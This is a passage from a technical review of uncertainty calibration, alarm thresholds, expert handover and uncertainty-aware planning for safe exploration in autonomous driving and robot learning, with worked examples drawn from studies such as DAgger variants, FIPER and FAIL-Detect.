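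If the errors can't exceed 50°, the width can't exceed 50° by more than one adjustment, because an interval that wide always contains the outcome. The left side is then at most about 0.05 after 1,000 steps and 0.005 after 10,000, even if the road changes or the policy keeps learning.

The guarantee covers only the average miss rate over time, not the rate in particular conditions. If a car spends 95 of every 100 steps on dry roads and five on wet ones, the method could miss on all five wet steps and five of the dry ones and still have exactly the guaranteed 10% miss rate. The method also adjusts only after a miss. That may be soon enough for predicted positions, but if a miss means a crash, the car could crash on its first wet bend before the method adjusts.

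### When interventions hide the outcome

Suppose the car brakes whenever the predicted risk exceeds 20%, and that the 100 steps rated at 30% would lead to 60 violations without braking. The car brakes at all 100 steps, which prevents the violations. The log now holds 100 steps with a predicted risk of 30% and no violations, so recalibrating on this log would lower the 30% to zero. In the next round, the car doesn't brake at such steps and has the 60 violations.

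In a reliability diagram, this appears as a sudden drop in observed violations just above the alarm threshold. Excluding steps with an intervention removes the false zeros, but it also removes all the data above the threshold, the part of the scale that matters most.

Wang and colleagues stress the difference between the action a policy proposes and the action that takes place. A model trained on the proposed action and the actual result would attribute the result to an action the car never took. A zero is correct if the designer wants to predict the risk of the whole system, including the brakes, but it can't be used to estimate what would have happened without them. The log should therefore record both actions and whether an intervention took place.

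Only letting some proposed actions go ahead can supply the missing outcomes. If the system lets each flagged action through with probability $q$, chosen at random, it can estimate the risk of all $n$ flagged actions as

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{u_i\,y_i}{q}$$

where $u_i$ is 1 if action $i$ went ahead and 0 if not. With 100 alarms and $q = 0.1$, about ten actions go ahead. If six of them end in a violation, the estimate is $(6/0.1)/100 = 60\%$, with a margin of roughly 30 percentage points either way.

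Nobody should run such trials on a public road at speed. They are reasonable where the harm is small, as with the slow vehicles of Kahn and colleagues, which could withstand a gentle bump. But a bend that is safe at walking pace may not be safe at 15 miles per hour, so low-harm trials measure only a related risk, and estimating the actual risk from it requires physics or judgement. If even a small violation would be unacceptable, the risk above the threshold can only be extrapolated.

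### When optimisation finds the errors

An agent looks for actions with high predicted reward and low predicted risk, and some actions look good only because the model has underestimated their danger. Suppose ten available actions each carry a true risk of 10%, and the model's risk estimates are independent and normally distributed around that figure with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest of the ten will typically be about 5.4%. With a hundred actions, the lowest will typically be about 2.5%, so a planner that always picks the action with the lowest estimate would run about four times the estimated risk. Searching over more actions would widen this gap.

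Recalibrating on the actions the planner chose, instead of on all those it considered, handles this case. Outcomes predicted at 2.5% would occur 10% of the time in that data, so the correction would raise the estimate. The problem is also easy to detect, because predictions match outcomes on randomly chosen actions but are too low on those the planner selects.

The wet bends hidden in the 2% bin are harder to deal with. If they lie on a shortcut, a policy that maximises reward while keeping the stated risk below 5% will learn to take it. Steps on these bends could then rise from ten in the old data to 500 in the new, where the score would predict ten violations and about 450 would occur. The score was perfectly calibrated on the old data, but the policy moved to the part of the bin where it was wrong. Recalibration would correct the score only after the crashes had happened.

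Wang and colleagues make the general point that average calibration doesn't show whether the estimates are calibrated for the plans selected for execution. They suggest running the same candidate plans through the learned model and an independent simulator, then counting how many hazardous plans the model ranks near the top. This can reveal the shortcut before the car takes it, as long as the simulator models wet tyres accurately. If the model and the simulator were both built from the same dry-weather data, they would probably make the same mistake.

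### When violations are rare or the ensemble agrees

Good policies cause few violations, which leaves little data for calibrating the score. If a bin contains $n$ independent steps and no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk is about $3/n$. For 100 steps, that bound is about 3%. Showing that the risk is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 steps without a violation.

The effective number of examples is often much smaller than the number of frames. At six frames per second with a three-second horizon, a single crash produces 18 frames labelled "violation". The 60 violations in the 1,000-step example could therefore come from three or four crashes, perhaps all at one bend. Resampling whole drives instead of single frames gives a more accurate margin of error, which is usually much wider.

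A correction fitted to so few events changes greatly with one more crash. Isotonic regression is especially problematic because it assigns a risk of exactly zero to every score below that of the lowest-scoring violation, however few examples there are. Bins with equal numbers of steps keep the statistical error roughly even, as Ovadia and colleagues note, but only by mixing the few dangerous steps with many safer ones. Near misses provide more data, as they did for Xiong and colleagues, but the correction is then calibrated for near misses, and the share of them that would become crashes may be quite different on a wet road.

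Ensembles bring a separate problem, because their members can all make the same mistake. Suppose that each steering prediction contains a shared error $b$ and an individual error with variance $v$. The spread between members reveals $v$, while the expected squared error of the average of $K$ members is

$$b^2+\frac{v}{K}$$

With $b = 3°$, $v = 1$ and $K = 5$, the members differ by about 1° and their average is wrong by about 3°. Adding members would reduce only the second term. This problem shows up as a group of held-out cases where the members disagree little but the errors are large.

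Variance scaling can widen the intervals to match observed errors, but because it multiplies the spread, the interval still has zero width where the ensemble members agree completely. Adding a constant to every variance avoids this but adds the same caution everywhere. Neither correction shows where the members share an error. Training them on different data or adding random priors makes identical mistakes less likely. A separate check of how familiar a state is could catch some of the remaining mistakes, because it doesn't depend on the members disagreeing.

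### A guarantee that depends on calibration

Recent work on provably safe exploration shows how much can depend on these numbers. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present SOOPER, a method that switches to a cautious starting policy when its pessimistic estimate of future cost gets too high. They prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within its limit in every training episode. The proof needs a learned model with a prediction $\mu_n(s,a)$ of the next state and an uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$, such that the true dynamics $f$ satisfy

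$$|f(s,a)-\mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)$$

for all states and actions, in every episode $n$, with a suitable multiplier $\beta_n$. Wendl and colleagues call such a model well-calibrated, and they name the method of Kuleshov and colleagues as a practical way to achieve calibration.

"Calibrated" means something much stricter in the proof than it does for Kuleshov and colleagues. They aim for the right share of outcomes inside each interval, averaged over cases like those in the calibration set, so a 90% interval should miss one time in ten. The proof requires every outcome to fall inside its interval, except for a small overall probability that the whole guarantee fails. It also assumes that the designer knows a limit on how complicated the true dynamics can be, which doesn't straightforwardly apply to the neural networks used in the practical version. A recalibrated model could pass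 every coverage test on held-out drives and still violate the proof's condition on the first wet bend, where the guarantee would matter most.

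## Setting alarm thresholds and handing over control

Even with a well-calibrated warning score, someone has to choose the value at which the car slows down, stops or hands control to a person. The right value depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, and on how rare real danger is.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Suppose the score is a calibrated probability $p$ that a crash will follow if the car carries on. Let $C_M$ be the cost of a missed danger and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm, such as a needless stop, and assume for now that stopping always prevents the crash. Carrying on has an expected cost of $pC_M$, and stopping has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_F$, so the car should stop when

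$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a crash is 999 times as bad as a needless stop, the alarm threshold should be a 0.1% probability of a crash. A threshold of 50% would be right only if the two were equally bad.

A raw score such as mutual information isn't a probability, so the designer has to work from detection rates instead. Let $\pi$ be the share of frames that precede a crash. If a threshold flags a share $d$ of those frames and a share $f$ of all the others, the average cost per frame is

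$$\pi(1-d)\,C_M + (1-\pi)f\,C_F$$

The designer can compute this for each possible threshold on held-out drives and pick the cheapest.

### When crashes are rare

The best threshold in the 2018 driving study flagged 73% of the moments three seconds before a crash and 28% of ordinary moments. Suppose one frame in 1,000 precedes a crash. Out of 100,000 frames, 100 precede a crash and the alarm flags 73 of them. It also flags 28% of the other 99,900, which is 27,972 frames. The share of alarm frames that are true warnings is

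$$\frac{73}{73 + 27{,}972} \approx 0.26\%$$

At six frames a second, the driver would get about 100 false alarm frames a minute.

One frame in 1,000 is still a high rate. With a three-second horizon, each crash accounts for 18 frames, so this car crashes every 50 minutes. A safer car would have fewer real warnings and nearly as many false ones. Even at one frame in 1,000, the false positive rate would have to fall from 28% to about 0.07% for half the alarm frames to be real at the same detection rate.

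The alarm could still be worth having, but with these numbers it lowers the average harm only if a missed danger is more than about 380 times as bad as a false alarm. Above about 2,660 times, it would be better still to treat every frame as an alarm, which in practice means always driving slowly.

### Waiting for more than one frame

A common remedy is a persistence rule, which raises the alarm only if the score stays above the threshold for several frames in a row, or for most of the last few. If frames were independent, the probability of six in a row above the threshold would be $0.28^6$, or about 0.05%, when no crash was coming, and $0.73^6$, or 15%, before a crash. Requiring six in a row would then raise the share of alarms that were correct from 0.26% to about 24%, but the alarm would miss most crashes.

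But consecutive frames are far from independent. At 15 miles per hour, the car moves just over a metre between images, so a shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably still be there in the next. Suppose nine out of ten false alarm frames are followed by another. The probability of six in a row is then $0.28 \times 0.9^5$, or about 17%. That is over 300 times the probability for independent frames, and the rule removes less than half of the false alarms.

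The same clustering makes the frame count a poor measure of how often false alarms interrupt the driver. In this example, false alarms last ten frames on average, so 100 false frames a minute amount to about ten interruptions. One interruption every six seconds is still intolerable, but the interruption rate is more useful than the frame count, and engineers can measure it by counting separate alarms over whole drives. They also need to account for the delay, because waiting for six frames uses up one of the three seconds before the crash.

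*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) compared alarms based on a single step with alarms based on several. The robot policies it tested had learned by imitation and stayed fixed, so the tests involved no exploration. The paper's detector, FIPER, adds up its scores over a sliding window of recent steps. Using only the current step flagged most successful runs as failures. The window greatly reduced these false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. Adding up the scores over the whole run could improve accuracy but gave much later warnings. The improvement came largely from failed runs lasting longer, which gives their totals more time to grow.

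FIPER also requires two kinds of evidence. One score measures how unfamiliar the camera images are, and the other how widely the policy's sampled actions spread. When both scores had to exceed their thresholds, the detector flagged 92% of the failures and 35% of the successes. When either was enough, it flagged nearly all the failures but also 95% of the successes. The two scores evidently make different mistakes, whereas a single score mostly repeats its mistakes in successive frames.

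### Three levels of response to an obstacle

An alarm can trigger different responses. In their 2019 driving tests, Michelmore and colleagues placed a simulated car 40 metres from a stationary vehicle and gave it three levels of warning. They mainly used decision confidence, the share of sampled networks that choose nearly the same steering angle as the car, with mutual information as a second check.

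| Decision confidence | Mutual information | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | 0.45 or less | Drive on |
| 0.7 or more | Above 0.45 | Slow down |
| From 0.6 up to 0.7 | Any | Slow down and alert the operator |
| Below 0.6 | Any | Brake and tell the operator to take control |

In an unfamiliar setting, the probability of avoiding a collision rose from 0.00 ± 0.05 to 0.90 ± 0.05. In the setting where the network had trained, the probability stayed at 1.00, and the car never stopped to request help. The network in these tests used mean-field variational inference.

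This is a large improvement, but the alarm was tuned on earlier runs towards the same obstacle, which it wouldn't have on a new road. Michelmore and colleagues first let each controller drive towards the obstacle with no alarm and watched how its uncertainty changed. They then set thresholds to catch similar peaks on later runs. This is a sensible way to tune an alarm, but it means the 0.90 measures how well the alarm catches a repeat of a known failure. During exploration, the alarm needs to catch the first failure of each kind, when there are no earlier runs of it to set thresholds from.

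The computer also needs to draw enough samples for the thresholds to be reliable. Suppose 80% of all possible sampled networks would agree with the car's action, which is well above both thresholds. If the computer draws only ten networks per image, fewer than six will agree about 3% of the time. At six images a second, the car would brake unnecessarily about once every five seconds. Drawing more samples would solve this. A persistence rule would too, because the car draws fresh samples for each image, so this part of the error is independent from frame to frame.

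### Letting an expert take over

The next two methods are closer to exploration because the learner acts while still learning. Both build on DAgger, an imitation method in which a learner and an expert share control. The expert gives the correct action for every state they visit, and the learner retrains on the growing dataset after each round. Letting the learner act takes the system to states the expert would not reach alone, often where the learner most needs instruction. Those states can also be dangerous, so the method needs a rule for who acts at each step.

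The original DAgger rule is a weighted coin flip, with the odds shifting towards the learner from round to round. An idealised version of a later method, SafeDAgger, lets the learner act if its action is close enough to the expert's. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, added uncertainty to this comparison. Their learner runs $N$ times with different dropout patterns, giving actions $a_1, \dots, a_N$, and the rule computes the share that fall within a distance $\tau$ of the expert's action $a^*$:

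$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big\{\|a_j - a^*\| \le \tau\big\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If $\hat p$ is at least a threshold $p$, the system executes the learner's average action. Otherwise, the expert acts.

Suppose the expert would steer at 4°, with $\tau = 2°$ and $p = 0.6$. On a familiar bend, the five runs might give 4°, 5°, 4°, 11° and 3°. Four of the five are within 2° of the expert's angle, so the learner steers. On the first wet bend, they might give −4°, 12°, 3°, 10° and −1°. The average is exactly 4°, so a rule based only on the average would let the learner steer. But only one of the five runs is within 2° of the expert's angle, so DropoutDAgger gives control to the expert.

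Menda and colleagues tested the rule on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, using $\tau = 0.3$, $p = 0.6$ and a dropout rate of 0.05. They measured safety as the reward that the expert and learner earned together, averaged over 50 episodes. DropoutDAgger scored as high on this measure as the expert acting alone, while the other ways of sharing control scored lower. Its learner improved about as fast as with the other methods. Adding noise to the learner's observations slowed learning with every method but did not reduce DropoutDAgger's safety score.

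In a second test, a simulated car had to leave a room 100 metres wide through a 20-metre exit. The expert had the car's exact position, while the learner had only noisy distance measurements in 100 directions. DropoutDAgger again matched the expert's safety score and had the best learning performance.

These results are encouraging, with two reservations. Reward is an indirect measure of safety, because an agent can score well on average and still have a few bad falls. Also, Menda and colleagues found $\tau$ and $p$ for HalfCheetah by grid search, which means training with many combinations and keeping the best. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but on a real robot the badly chosen combinations would cause the damage that the rule is meant to prevent.

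### Doubt and disagreement as separate tests

DropoutDAgger combines the learner's uncertainty and its distance from the expert in one number. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, separated them. An ensemble supplies a mean action $\bar a$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and the learner acts only if

$$\|\bar a - a^*\|^2 \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2 \le \chi$$

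The first condition limits the discrepancy between learner and expert, and the second limits the learner's doubt. The discrepancy condition alone can let the learner act in states where it agrees with the expert by luck. The doubt condition alone keeps the learner near states it has practised in, but does not limit how far it can depart from the expert there.

They compared the conditions separately on a simulated pendulum, using ten networks, six rounds of training and 30 repetitions. A run failed if it left the region from which the expert could bring the pendulum back to its target position. No runs failed with a doubt threshold of $\chi = 0.001$, but some failed with each of the two discrepancy thresholds, 0.1 and 0.05. The stricter threshold, 0.05, led to fewer failures than 0.1 but slower learning. Learning was fastest under the doubt rule.

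No failures in 30 repetitions is good evidence for such a small task, but by the earlier $3/n$ rule the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10% of repetitions. The comparison on HalfCheetah used five networks and measured only reward. For the same loss in the shared system's reward, the doubt rule produced a better learner than the discrepancy rule. Using both conditions always made the shared system more cautious but rarely improved the learner.

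Menda and colleagues state that the doubt rule assumes states unlike the expert's should tend to be closer to danger, because a good expert stays away from it. They note that this fails at bottlenecks, where the expert has to pass close to danger to reach the goal. A narrow bridge that the expert crosses every day would produce little doubt, although a small steering error there could be fatal. The discrepancy condition is more useful than the doubt rule in such places.

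### What the expert makes possible

An agent exploring by trial and error without an expert would lose most of this protection. It has no expert action $a^*$, so it can't compute DropoutDAgger's $\hat p$ or EnsembleDAgger's discrepancy. It can still estimate its own uncertainty, but it has no trusted controller to take over when uncertainty is high.

The expert's third contribution is to provide training examples. When the expert drives the first wet bend, the learner gets examples of how to take it, and its uncertainty there falls. Braking to a stop instead can keep the car safe, but the learner then learns something about stopping on wet roads and nothing about taking the bend. Its uncertainty will be just as high on the next visit, so the alarm will go off again, perhaps every time.

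Experts can also help to set the threshold. Menda and colleagues left $\tau$ and $\chi$ to the user, but they mention later work by Kelly and others that calibrated the thresholds in experiments with a real vehicle. A simple approach is to record the learner's doubt each time a human supervisor takes over. If the values were 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, a threshold at their average, 0.6, would have been too late for two of the four takeovers. A threshold just below 0.4 would have caught all four but raised more false alarms. Either way, nobody has to assign a number to the harm of a crash, because the threshold is based on how the supervisor balances risk against interruption.

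An algorithm could also learn the threshold by trial and error, with a penalty for handovers and a larger one for crashes. It would discover that a threshold was too high by crashing, so this learning should happen in a simulator.

### Switching to a more confident network

A car with several sensors may be able to switch controllers without a threshold. *Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system for a one-fifth-scale car on an oval track. Three networks learned to imitate an expert, one from satellite positioning data, one from the left camera and one from the right. At each step, the car follows the network with the lowest predictive variance. Lee and colleagues rejected a confidence-weighted average of the three outputs because it could steer the car straight at an obstacle, as in the earlier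 example of the parked car.

They report that a single network drove the track successfully but crashed when its input contained unforeseen noise, while the combined system kept driving even when several sensors failed. The networks' weights were fixed, so this is evidence about equipment faults rather than exploration. Choosing the network with the lowest variance works as long as at least one network is receiving input similar to its training data. If the variances are normally about 1 and a wet road raises them to 9, 10 and 12, the car follows the first network as usual. A threshold on the lowest variance would catch that case.

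Their variance includes both predicted noise and the disagreement between dropout runs. That makes sense for a broken camera, since the car should avoid a noisy input whatever the cause. This variance is less suited to finding which roads the car needs to practise on.

### A threshold from successful runs

Conformal methods can set a threshold without examples of failure or estimates of how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose a robot has completed a task successfully 99 times. The method records the highest score from each run, sorts these 99 peaks and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest. If the next successful run is of the same kind, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among all the peaks. Only the five highest ranks are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm during the run is 5%.

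In general, with $n$ runs and a permitted false alarm rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest peak, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For $\alpha = 5\%$ this takes at least 19 runs, because with 18 the formula asks for the 19th smallest of 18 peaks. The 5% is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With one particular set of 99, the true rate will typically be a couple of percentage points higher or lower.

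Using peaks avoids the problem of dependent frames, because each run contributes one number however similar its frames are. The guarantee is also more meaningful because it applies to whole drives. A rule that wrongly flagged 5% of frames would produce 180 false-alarm frames in a ten-minute drive at six frames a second, whereas the conformal rule raises no alarm on 95% of successful drives.

The guarantee covers only successful runs. A score made of random numbers would meet it and catch about 5% of failures. Römer and colleagues note that their own guarantee also concerns only recognising successes, and that a guarantee about failures would require failure data. Their best overall results came from a different type of threshold, which lacks even the guarantee for successes and allowed the detector to flag 35% of successful runs. With a conformal band, the detector flagged 16% of successful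 runs but caught only 72% of failures.

The condition that runs be "of the same kind" is hard for an exploring agent to meet. When its policy changes, it produces new kinds of run, and the threshold becomes outdated for the same reasons that calibration does. The agent may also have no successful runs early in training, when it most needs an alarm.

### Detecting robot failures without failure data

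Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, applied this idea to robot arms that had learned by imitation. Their system, FAIL-Detect, computes a single score from camera features and the robot's position, and in some versions also from its planned actions. It compares this score with a threshold that changes during the task. The threshold at each moment is the average score of successful runs at that point, plus a margin based on how far other successful runs depart from that average. This suits a robot that repeats a task on a similar schedule. It would be harder to apply to a car, which may reach the same bend after 20 seconds on one drive and 40 on another.

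The team compared several scores. The best, logpZO, uses a network that learns to transform observations from successful runs into standard bell-shaped noise. An unfamiliar observation tends to land far from the centre, and the score is its squared distance from there. Another score, random network distillation, trains one network to copy the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The copy is accurate on familiar data but usually not on other data.

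The simulated tests covered four tasks, such as placing a square nut on a peg, each in normal conditions and with the camera moved up by 10 centimetres partway through. On the real two-armed robot, the tasks were folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures use the best score for each case, so they are higher than choosing one score in advance would give. The logpZO score was among the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons.

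In normal conditions, one of the policies completed the simulated task of moving a drinks can 98% of the time. If a detector with such accuracy caught 76% of the policy's failures and passed 76% of its successes, only 6% of the runs it flagged would be failures. The figure is so low because failures are rare, and rare crashes cause the same difficulty on the road.

The methods also differed in speed. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier detector that checks for sudden changes between one planned movement and the next. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this detector needed 256 sampled plans and 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO. In nearly all the simulated cases, it raised the alarm after the average successful run would have ended.

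The result most relevant to exploration came when Xu and colleagues changed the real robot's surroundings. They crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or replaced the white and grey towels used in training with a green one. With thresholds set from normal runs, most detectors got worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Setting thresholds from successful runs in the new setting helped, but an exploring agent wouldn't have such runs yet. Xu and colleagues note that the successful runs in the new settings were often slow or jerky, so perhaps some of these alarms deserved attention.

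In the real-robot tests, the margin came from only 12 to 23 successful runs, depending on the test. With fewer than 19 runs, no finite threshold can guarantee a false alarm rate of 5% or less. With 12 runs, the lowest rate a finite threshold can guarantee is about 8%, even when it is set at the highest peak.

### When stopping or handing over is unsafe

The first threshold formula assumed that stopping always works and does no harm. Suppose instead that an intervention prevents a share $e$ of crashes, costs $c$ in lost time, and has a probability $r$ of causing an equally bad crash itself, such as a collision from behind. Intervening then pays only when

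$$p > \frac{c/C_M + r}{e}$$

If $c/C_M$ is 0.001 and $e$ is 0.8, a harmless intervention is worthwhile when the risk exceeds about 0.13%. If braking causes a crash one time in 200, the threshold rises to 0.75%. Because $r$ depends on the traffic, the same warning may justify braking on an empty test track but not on a busy motorway.

The warning must also leave enough distance to brake. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels about 80 metres in three seconds. It needs about 52 metres to stop on a dry road, where the tyres can brake at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. On a wet road where they manage only 0.4, it needs about 91 metres, so a three-second warning would be too late for a full stop even if the response were instant. Bends leave less grip for braking because the tyres also need grip to turn. If turning uses 80% of the grip, at most 60% is left for braking, and a sudden hard stop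 could cause the skid that the alarm was meant to prevent. It is safer to slow down gently on a weak warning before the bend than to wait for a strong warning in the middle of it.

Handing control to a person brings other risks. If the driver needs two seconds to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel, a three-second warning leaves one second to act. Frequent false alarms make this worse, since a driver who gets ten a minute will soon stop taking them seriously. Michelmore and colleagues describe a trade-off between safety and autonomy, in which overcautious thresholds prompt the user constantly. But past some point, more prompts may also reduce safety. In their tests, they counted a stop in front of the obstacle as a success and did not report how well a human operator then took over.

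The DAgger experiments avoided the problem because the experts were computer programs. In the simulated room, control could pass between learner and expert every tenth of a second, too fast for a human driver to follow. A system with a human supervisor needs a slower rule, for example one that takes control from the network when confidence falls below 0.6 and returns it only after confidence has stayed above 0.8 for several seconds. The car also needs something safe to do by itself until the driver has taken the wheel.

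## Building caution into action choice and policy updates

An alarm stays off for every uncertainty score below its threshold, so a car that scores just under the threshold drives as if it were on a familiar road. Some methods have no threshold and use the uncertainty estimate directly to choose each action. As uncertainty rises, the car slows down more or leaves more distance. Methods can also build caution into the policy update, where it affects what the policy learns from a bad action but not what the car does at that moment.

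### A cautious estimate of collision risk

Kahn and colleagues built caution into action choice for their small robots. Each robot has a network that takes in the current camera image and a planned sequence of movements, and learns from past runs whether such a sequence ended in a collision. Its raw output $f$ can be any number, and the logistic function turns it into a probability:

$$L(y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-y}}$$

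Bootstrapping and dropout together supply many versions of the network, which give $f$ a mean and a standard deviation. The planner then uses a deliberately high estimate of the risk:

$$\tilde P = L\big(\text{mean}(f) + \lambda \times \text{standard deviation}(f)\big)$$

The designer chooses $\lambda$. If the networks' average output is −4, a planner with $\lambda = 0$ ignores uncertainty and estimates the risk at 1.8%. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate rises to $L(-3.5)$, or about 3%, if the standard deviation is 0.5, and to $L(0)$, or 50%, if the standard deviation is 4.

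The formula adds the standard deviation before applying the logistic function. This order matters because the function is nearly flat at both ends, where it turns large disagreements between outputs into tiny differences in probability. Suppose two versions of the network output −14 and −6, and $\lambda = 2$. The mean is −10 and the standard deviation is 4, so the cautious estimate is $L(-2)$, about 12%. Converting to probabilities first gives roughly 0% and 0.25%, and the mean plus two standard deviations is then only 0.37%.

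The cost of a collision grows with the square of the robot's speed $v$, so the planner adds $\tilde P \times c v^2$ to the cost of falling short of the task, where $c$ is another constant that the designer sets. As an illustration, let the task cost be the squared difference from a target speed of 1.2 metres per second, and let $c = 10$. Ignoring any effect of speed on the risk itself, the cheapest speed is

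$$v = \frac{1.2}{1 + 10\tilde P}$$

When the cautious estimate of the risk is 3%, the robot drives at about 0.9 metres per second, and at 50% it slows to 0.2. It does this without an alarm or a separate safety controller. The planner compares a fixed list of movements (190 straight paths for a small drone, 49 curves for a model car), carries out the first step of the one with the lowest penalty, and then plans again.

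### Drones and a car that learn by colliding

These experiments are evidence about exploration, because the robots used the cautious estimate while they were still learning.

| | Simulated drone | Real drone | Real model car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target speed, metres per second | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Bootstrapped networks | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Planning horizon, seconds | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Training runs per setting | 5 | 5 | 2 |
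| Effect of including uncertainty | Slower collisions, and slower learning at high $\lambda$ | Substantially fewer collisions, especially fast ones, but slower learning | 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second, similar final driving |

The simulation is the most informative of the three because it tests the rival explanation that adding anything to the risk estimate would make a robot slower and therefore safer. Kahn and colleagues replaced the uncertainty term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and the final flying worse. A constant of 100 made training much safer, but the drone made little progress on its task. With 100 added to $f$, the logistic function returns almost exactly 1 for nearly any plan, so the planner can no longer distinguish a path towards the obstacle from a path away from it. The uncertainty term gave better combinations of safety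 and speed, which suggests that it carried information about the surroundings.

Increasing the collision penalty, $c$, did not make training safer either, probably because a large penalty has little effect when the network wrongly estimates the risk as near zero, as it may in an unfamiliar place.

The real drone began with six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. During training, a pilot took over whenever a crash looked imminent, and the algorithm counted each takeover as a collision. The car trained without demonstrations or human takeovers, driving for about 15 minutes per training run. It hit things at full speed and registered each impact with switches on its front bumper. By the end of training, it completed almost 70% of its runs without a collision, with or without the uncertainty term. Chance could easily account for a 13% reduction in fast crashes over two training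 runs per setting.

The real drone's final performance stayed below its target when it used the uncertainty term. Kahn and colleagues offer two explanations. The planner never explores to find better strategies, so it may converge on a poor one. The uncertainty estimate may also stay too high, which would keep the robot slow indefinitely. Part of their estimate came from dropout at a fixed rate, which can keep the estimate too high in this way.

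### Steering around uncertain areas

Because slowing down isn't always safe, Lütjens and colleagues left speed out of their uncertainty penalty, and their simulated robot steers away from the part of the scene it can't predict. For each of 11 headings, the planner computes

$$\text{cost} = \lambda_v \mathrm{Var}(P) + \lambda_c \mathrm{E}(P) + \lambda_g t_{\text{goal}}$$

where $P$ is the predicted probability of a collision and $t_{\text{goal}}$ is the estimated time to the goal. Five networks with memory for past observations each make twenty dropout passes, and the resulting 100 samples take 32 milliseconds per step on a modest server.

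In a small demonstration, Lütjens and colleagues trained a simple network only on obstacles to the robot's right, then put one on its left. For headings that led straight into the obstacle, the network sometimes predicted a collision and sometimes didn't. But the variance was higher for those headings than for others, so a planner that penalises variance would pick a heading well clear of the obstacle.

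The final weights were $\lambda_v = 200$, $\lambda_c = 25$ and $\lambda_g = 2$. One extra second of travel therefore counts as much as eight extra percentage points of collision risk, or as much as a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of ten percentage points). With these weights, the planner would choose a heading on which every sample predicts a certain collision over one on which half the samples do and half predict no collision. Before counting travel time, the first heading has a penalty of 25. The second has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is $12.5 + 50 = 62.5$. The estimate of Kahn and colleagues can't produce this ordering, because its risk never exceeds 100%, however large the uncertainty is.

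In tests after training, the robot collided less often than one trained without the penalty ($\lambda_v = 0$) when observations were noisy or lacked the obstacle's position or velocity. When observations were randomly missing, the penalty didn't reduce collisions, but the robot trained with it reached its goal sooner. The two robots performed about equally well in the conditions they had trained in. The evidence of a benefit is therefore limited to finished policies in unfamiliar conditions, and during training the same robot treated uncertainty in the opposite way.

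### From seeking uncertainty to avoiding it

Lütjens and colleagues raised the penalty weight $\lambda_v$ linearly from −50,000 to 200. A negative weight turns the penalty into a bonus, so the robot at first headed for whatever it could least predict.

The weight on the uncertainty penalty rises during training because an agent that avoids uncertainty from the outset may never find a good policy. In one task, a fixed obstacle stood between the robot and its goal. The untrained networks' predictions were useless, so the robot headed for the goal and hit the obstacle. When the obstacle was close to the start and the penalty was constant, training got stuck at a policy that collided in 80% of runs. With the rising weight, the robot tried headings away from the goal early on and settled on a policy with fewer collisions, averaged over five sessions. When the obstacle was further away, both versions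 learned to avoid nearly all collisions.

On a straight line from −50,000 to 200, the weight stays negative for $50{,}000/50{,}200$, or 99.6%, of the schedule. At the start, a variance of 0.0005 gives a bonus of 25, which cancels the full cost of a collision that is certain to happen. This is acceptable in simulation, but the study can't count as evidence that uncertainty makes exploration safer, because the weight rewarded uncertainty for most of the schedule.

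Research on exploration often deliberately treats uncertainty as a bonus. For example, *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) presents DEVOTE, a method designed to reach new states efficiently. DEVOTE builds on the random prior functions of Osband and colleagues, and measures novelty by the part of the random function that training has not cancelled. Another network estimates how much novelty the agent can reach later, so the bonus can draw the agent towards distant unfamiliar states as well as nearby ones. DEVOTE trains two policies. The first maximises estimated reward, while the second maximises estimated reward plus the novelty bonus and chooses every action during training.

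Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested DEVOTE on five simulated tasks, with five runs each. Three tasks had no reward. On two of these, DEVOTE visited more of the available states than four other methods, and on the third it matched the best of them. On the two robot tasks with rewards, it earned the highest return. Its objective has no term for harm, so if the wet bend is the least familiar part of the map, the agent will go there early and repeatedly.

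### When to seek uncertainty and when to avoid it

Whether uncertainty should earn a bonus or a penalty depends on how much harm a failure would do compared with the value of what the agent could learn. Suppose a wet shortcut would add one unit of reward per drive over the next 1,000 drives if the tyres grip, and the chance that they grip is one half. Trying it once has an expected gain of 500. If a crash loses 10 units, as it might in a simulator that simply restarts, the expected loss is 5 and a bonus makes sense. If a crash loses 10,000 units, the expected loss is 5,000 and the car should avoid the shortcut, even though the uncertainty is the same.

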